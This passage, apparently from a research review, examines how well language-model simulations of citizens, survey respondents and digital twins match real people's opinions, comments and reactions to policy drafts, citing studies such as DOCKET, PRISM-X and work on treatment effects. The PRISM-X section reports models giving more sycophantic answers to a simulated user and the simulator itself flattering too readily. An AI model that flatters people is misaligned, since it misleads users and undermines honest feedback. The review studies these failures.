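The obvious remedy is to simulate several people with different interests. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has agents with different backgrounds discuss a policy, and if they fail to agree, it reports that as a result. Minority objections therefore stay visible instead of being lost in an average.

In the road-charging example, the council could simulate four residents, one for each objection. All four objections would then appear, each with a 25% share, and the total variation distance would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. But the council wouldn't have learned anything about the residents from the simulation. It would have had to think of disabled access first, and the equal shares would come from its own list.

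*DOCKET* tested seven personas, including a labor union and an industry representative. Using them with GPT-5 raised the share of the public's claims that the model also made from 37.8% to 60.4%, mostly because models with personas generally wrote three to six times as many claims. The share of the model's claims that matched a human one rose only from 18.1% to 20.3%. When asked to write as a union, models changed their position but still argued mainly about procedure and costs.

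Giving GPT-5 relevant facts and studies raised that second share further, to 24.7%, though its coverage of the public's claims fell to 28.6%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack "information, not instruction". People had supplied the facts given to GPT-5, in their comments on other rules.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), simulated people discuss a policy while another agent revises the draft. In one experiment, the same simulated people then judged whether the final draft satisfied them. A good result shows that the system can satisfy its own personas. If the personas lack an objection that real residents have, it won't appear in the discussion or affect the final rating.

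*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) rejects simulated deliberation more fundamentally, arguing that it differs from the real thing "not in fidelity but in kind" because language models bring no differing perspectives to it. That argument may be too sweeping for someone who only wants a list of possible objections. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) found that simulated citizens misrepresented public opinion but produced varied arguments on both sides. They suggest using simulated citizens to raise arguments for people to consider, although they had no data to test this. A council could do this before consulting residents, but it would still have to ask them which objections they share and what the list missed.

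## Simulated opinions tested against surveys and real participants

Simulated opinions are easier to check than simulated comments. Thousands of people have already answered survey questions about public policy, so a researcher can have a language model play those people, ask it the same questions, and compare the answers.

### How a survey test works

In some tests, the researcher tells the model whom to play, describing the person by a few traits, such as age, sex and education, or by hundreds of their earlier answers. Other tests ask the model for a whole group's answers at once. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, most earlier work estimated the group's answers from the probability that a model gave to each answer option. Asking the model to state what share of the group would choose each option has since worked better.

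A simulator can match real opinions at one level and miss them at another. Suppose half of a city's residents strongly support a road charge (5 on a five-point scale) and half strongly oppose it (1). A simulator that gives every resident a 3 gets the average right but misses the spread. Another might produce the right number of 1s and 5s but give the 5s to drivers and the 1s to bus passengers, when the reverse is true. A third might get both groups right and still be wrong about most individuals. For policy feedback, the spread and the subgroups matter most, because they affect which objections come up and who raises them.

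Survey answers differ from feedback on a draft, though. Someone who ticks "oppose" may object to the price, the cameras or the mayor, and *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) points out that closed polls usually miss such reasons. Someone commenting on a draft also chooses what to raise and may propose a change.

The European Commission's consultation on its AI Act collected both questionnaire answers and free text. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model predicted each organisation's questionnaire answers from its text. Even with a revised prompt and worked examples, the correlations between predicted and actual answers were only 0.046 to 0.163. The model may have interpreted the texts poorly, or the texts may not have covered the questionnaire's topics. In either case, one can't assume that a simulator that predicts people's questionnaire answers correctly would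 also write comments that match theirs.

Failing a survey test is more informative than passing one. If every simulated resident supports a policy that 40% of real residents oppose, the simulated comments will probably lack the opponents' objections. But even when the simulated and real percentages match, we don't know what the simulated opponents would write or whether a revised draft would change their minds.

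### The first comparisons

Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that a demographic description was enough to move GPT-3's survey answers towards those of the group described, according to Spangher and colleagues. That year, Santurkar and colleagues published OpinionQA, which compares models' answers with those of Americans in Pew opinion polls. They found that the models' opinions didn't match those of US demographic groups, according to Jang and colleagues. Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries. In both the US and the international study, a prompt could move the answers towards a named group or country.

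According to *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers could match broad averages but varied too little, changed with the prompt, and showed different relationships between variables than human surveys did.

### Groups whose members all agree

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that, because of how companies train these models, they are likely to misportray a group, by giving its members views they don't typically hold, and to flatten it, by making its members too alike. They support this with studies of four models, involving 3,200 human participants and 16 demographic identities. They also object that naming an identity in a prompt can reduce a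 person to it.

Both errors persist in much newer models. Jang and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol play 640 South Koreans and choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. On one question about work and family, practically all the simulated citizens took the same side, compared with 61% of real ones. On a housing question, the figures were 98% and 53%. The average gap over the eight questions was 31 percentage points, whereas assuming an even split on every question would have given an average gap of 9 points.

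The simulated citizens' detailed life stories didn't help. The gap was 30 points with only four demographic traits and 41 with no description at all. On the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave an identical pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. The differences between groups didn't resemble the real ones either. In 110 comparisons, such as whether older people favoured a position more than younger people, the simulation got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. None of the six models Jang and colleagues tested got the direction right in more than half the comparisons.

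The same loss of variety appears in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which compares human answers to ten questions with answers from Gemini and GPT-5 mini. Both models gave the most popular answer too often on all ten. On interest in politics, 35% of people chose it, compared with 80% of Gemini's simulated people and 89% of GPT-5 mini's. But on trust, the models' averages were wrong in opposite directions. Gemini's simulated people were about half a standard deviation less trusting than real people, and GPT-5 mini's were more trusting by about the same amount. A correction designed for one model could therefore make another less accurate.

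*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) used GPT-4 to simulate men's and women's opinions on abortion, where the researchers expected the two groups to differ. The simulated men and women differed by only 0.07 on the answer scale, compared with 1.09 to 2.09 for three versions of the older GPT-3.5.

### Political divisions without political variety

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, studied choices between policy proposals. These choices are closer to a drafting decision than most survey questions are. They collected 20 choices from each of 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians, and had open models choose as if they were those people. In Chile, the models chose the same proposal as the person 51.0 to 57.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

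Simply picking whichever proposal was more popular with other people matched the person's choice 67.9% of the time on a set of Chilean choices held back for testing, compared with 53.0 to 61.4% for the models. This rule did have the advantage of using real answers from the same survey. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed 12.3 to 31.2% of the models' choices across the three countries.

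Part of the problem was the prompt, which gave each person's place on a left–right scale as a number without saying which end was which. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia measured how strongly each proposal divided left from right, and in Chile the simulated divisions correlated at −0.44 with the real ones. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, had apparently reversed the scale. When the researchers labelled the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to +0.41 in Chile, and it also rose in France and Brazil.

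But the simulated people remained too alike. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed everyone on a two-dimensional map according to their choices, and in the main comparisons the simulated people had only 0.4 to 10.5% of the variance of the real ones. Labelling the scale didn't restore the missing variety, and in Chile the labels reduced it further. The simulated answers showed a recognisable left and right, which could easily hide how little the simulated people within each camp differed.

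### Twins built from hundreds of answers

A digital twin is a simulation of one real person, based on a large amount of data about them. If simulations based on a few demographic traits are stereotyped, using hundreds of a person's own answers might make the simulation more like that person.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two early tests with encouraging results. In one, a team used two-hour interviews to build digital twins of more than 1,000 people. On the General Social Survey, a US opinion survey, the twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. The other test, Twin-2K-500, built twins from more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, and these reached 88% on a similar measure.

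Peng and colleagues invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 played each of them with all their earlier answers in its prompt. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. For each outcome, accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average distance between twin's and person's answers}}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

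| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins given only 14 demographic traits. The extra answers did help the twins rank people in the right order. For example, suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. With only their demographics, the model might predict 3 for both. With all their answers, it might predict 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still one point off for each.

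High accuracy in the table can also be misleading, since random answers already score 0.629. The interview study reported a much higher correlation than 0.20, but it compared answers across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure just by rating generally popular statements highly. Peng and colleagues compared people on the same question, which is the relevant comparison for predicting who will object.

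The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking five randomly chosen people. (Peng and colleagues calculated this slightly differently and got about ten people.) Asking more twins wouldn't reduce this error much, because they tend to share the same bias. They were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare and more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they represented. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, and their answers correlated less with people's on political questions.

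Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results, and the best correlation in any version was 0.23. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which is more encouraging, used open models to build twins from an existing German panel survey. Their accuracy and correlations were in the same range as those of published twins based on purpose-made interviews or surveys. If that accuracy is good enough, using existing surveys would make twins much cheaper to build.

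### PRISM-X: people and their counterparts in conversation

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared real and simulated people who both talked with models and judged them. They invited back 530 people whose chatbot conversations are in PRISM. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- Meta's ordinary Llama 3.1 8B
- the same model with further training on the preferences of everyone in PRISM
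- a version that had also learned the participant's own preferences
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

The participants sent the same opening message to four models, continued each conversation as they wished, and then ranked the models. They did this four times, each time on a different theme: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing.

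GPT-4o simulated the same participants, using their demographics, their own descriptions of their values and what they had said they wanted from AI. In one condition, it read a participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it first held four conversations of its own, as a simulated user in a benchmark would, and then ranked the models.

On average, the simulation matched people's judgments closely. The models' overall strengths, calculated from the rankings, correlated with the human results at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and at 0.98 when it held the conversations itself. Four models are few for a correlation, but the strengths were also close in size. GPT-4o put all four models in the same order as people did when it held the conversations itself. When it read the real ones, it swapped the top two, which people's rankings didn't clearly separate.

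It was much less successful at predicting individuals:

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's τ | Right favourite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings of the models | 0.57 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3 |

Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings are identical and averages 0 if one of them is random. A value of 0.11 means that GPT-4o ordered about 56% of model pairs as the participant did, compared with 50% by guessing. Based on the published odds, always naming the most popular model would have identified the participant's favourite about a third of the time. GPT-4o did no better after its own conversations, even though it was told whom it was playing.

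The overall ranking could still come out right because many of the individual errors cancelled out. GPT-4o strongly favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in 7.2%, while people slightly preferred the last position. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias affected all four models equally. With a fixed order, it could easily have decided the ranking.

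GPT-4o and people also favoured long, specific and sycophantic answers to about the same degree. The two models with further training gave longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers than the other two, so these shared preferences probably explain much of the agreement.

### Different conversations, same ranking

The conversations themselves were not much alike. A language model graded the users' messages from 1 to 10:

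| Trait of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters or agrees too readily | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treats the assistant as a companion | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteers personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeats phrases from its profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Writes naturally | 7.28 | 2.27 |

GPT-4o also chose safer subjects. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or UK immigration, while GPT-4o tended towards universal basic income and remote work. If a policy benchmark let this simulator choose the subject, it would miss some of the most divisive ones. (The choice of subject doesn't explain the poor individual predictions, because they were about as poor when GPT-4o began with the participant's real opening message.)

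The models under evaluation also behaved differently with GPT-4o as the user. Their answers were 0.41 points more sycophantic and 1.25 points more opinionated on the 10-point scale than with human users. In the human conversations, more flattery from either side tended to lead to more flattery from the other, so it could build up. When GPT-4o flattered a model more, the model's next reply tended to be less flattering. A test for runaway flattery that used this simulator could therefore miss the problem, even though the simulator ranked the models correctly.

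Kirk and colleagues used a simple persona prompt with an older model, and they expect more advanced simulators to do better. Their results suggest that even a crude simulator may be good enough for choosing between models on average, but they don't support using one to find out what a particular person wants.

### Simulated consultation and deliberation

Some companies sell "synthetic audiences", simulated respondents meant to predict how the public will react to a proposal. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) cautions that there is no evidence these audiences reproduce the breadth of real people's preferences. Few studies have compared simulated participants with the real participants in a consultation or deliberation.

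The most extensive comparison is the *DOCKET* test on 558 draft US rules. The models were much better at imitating how people argue and write than at making the same points. About 65 to 82% of their types of argument and habits of style matched those of real commenters, while 18 to 30% of their claims did. More than half of their claims addressed a subject that real commenters had raised but made a point that none of them had made.

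Where a model and a member of the public did address the same point, they agreed in 43 to 66% of cases, depending on the model, while two members of the public agreed in 75%. Division among the public therefore doesn't fully explain the models' disagreement with it. The models also underrepresented some concerns. For example, about three quarters of labour unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims.

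Jang and colleagues also had their simulated Koreans debate. Six of them, three on each side, spoke once in each of three rounds and privately stated their position before the debate and after each round. Between 35% and 50% changed sides. They answered one another's points and gave reasons for both sides, so a reader would probably conclude that they had persuaded each other.

Jang and colleagues then repeated the debates without letting the participants see what the others said. In five of the six models they tested, the groups ended up divided in nearly the same way as in the original debates, so persuasion evidently didn't cause most of the changes in opinion. Adding one line to remind the simulated citizens of their starting position sharply reduced these changes, so whoever writes the prompt can make them look open-minded or stubborn.

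In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, in which a panel answered the same survey before, during and after a period of information and discussion. Jang and colleagues based simulated participants on 498 real people's answers to the first survey. The simulation reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. This is only one poll on one subject, but the simulation was based on unusually good information about the people it represented.

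### When the proposal changes

A council that revises its road-charging draft wants to know how many supporters the revision will gain or lose. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the real support before and after the change, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ the simulated support. The error in the simulated effect is

$$(s_1 - s_0) - (r_1 - r_0) = (s_1 - r_1) - (s_0 - r_0).$$

Suppose real support rises from 40% to 44%. One simulator puts it at 43% before and 41% after. It is within three points both times, but it shows a loss of two points where there was a gain of four. Another simulator gives 60% and 64%, which is far too high both times and exactly right about the effect. Anyone who chose between them by their accuracy on a survey would pick the wrong one. (The stance gap in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* applies the same subtraction to pushback.)

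Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy in a real experiment. In 62 countries, 59,508 people had either read one of 11 messages about climate change or taken part in similar exercises, or had been in a control group. Researchers then recorded their beliefs, their support for climate policies and their effort on a task that earned trees for planting. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku played the same people, reading the same material. Li and Ji also tested two ordinary statistical regressions. These are the average errors on a 100-point scale:

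| Method | Error in individual answers | Error in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Language models, with answers from similar people | 22.8–25.0 | Higher than with the basic prompt in 8 of 9 cases |
| Language models, told to reason from values to actions | No consistent change | 5.4–5.8 |

With the basic prompt, the language models predicted individuals' answers nearly as accurately as the regressions did, but their errors about effects were twice as large. The regressions had learned from human results, so comparing the prompts with each other is more informative. The prompt that made individual answers most accurate usually made the effects less accurate, yet a researcher who had only survey answers would have chosen it. Across countries, errors about individuals were almost unrelated to errors about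 effects, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

Li and Ji suspect that the models link attitudes and behaviour too closely. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with effort on the tree-planting task, compared with 0.39 among GPT-4o mini's simulated people. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt with the smallest effect errors raised the simulated correlation to 0.75. The models did better on attitudes. When Li and Ji reversed the message of a text, simulated belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, while simulated effort showed no consistent pattern.

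The three models are small and inexpensive, and the experiments all concern climate change. However, two more climate experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent link between the two kinds of accuracy. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to screen ideas before testing them on people.

### A resident who turns into someone else

A simulated experiment can also go wrong because the simulated person changes with what is being tested. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old man who talks with one of two health coaches. The model may start to write as a serious athlete if the coach is technical, and as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. A difference in satisfaction with the coaches might then come from the change in the simulated man.

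The same could happen with the road charge. If a prompt says only that the person is a 45-year-old resident, the model may fill in the missing details differently for each draft. It may write as a shopkeeper when the draft exempts delivery vans and as an office worker when it doesn't. Support would then be higher for the draft with the exemption, even if the exemption had changed nobody's mind.

Written out, with $L$ for the traits in the prompt, $X$ for the person's full set of traits and $A$ for the draft, the average simulated response $Y$ is

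$$E[Y \mid A, L] = \sum_X E[Y \mid A, X, L]\,P(X \mid A, L).$$

The last term can differ between the two drafts in a simulation, but in a randomised experiment with people it is the same for both, because reading a draft doesn't change anyone's occupation.

Lin and colleagues checked for this by asking simulated people about traits the experiment couldn't have changed, such as their race or citizenship. In one experiment, the simulated people read a leading statement before a survey question. In others, they discussed a book or film with an assistant that praised or criticised it. The answers about fixed traits often differed between conditions, though two of the smaller models showed little difference in the film experiment.

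To remedy this, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people for more details about themselves and then kept those details the same in both conditions. In the survey experiment, this made the two groups more alike, although adding region, income, education and marital status initially made them less alike in several models. Questions closely related to the experiment worked better. For the road charge, that would mean specifying whether the resident drives to work or depends on deliveries, and using the same answers for both drafts.

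These experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether the corrected effects are closer to those in real people. A council could hold its simulated resident's job and commute constant and still get the wrong reaction to the exemption.
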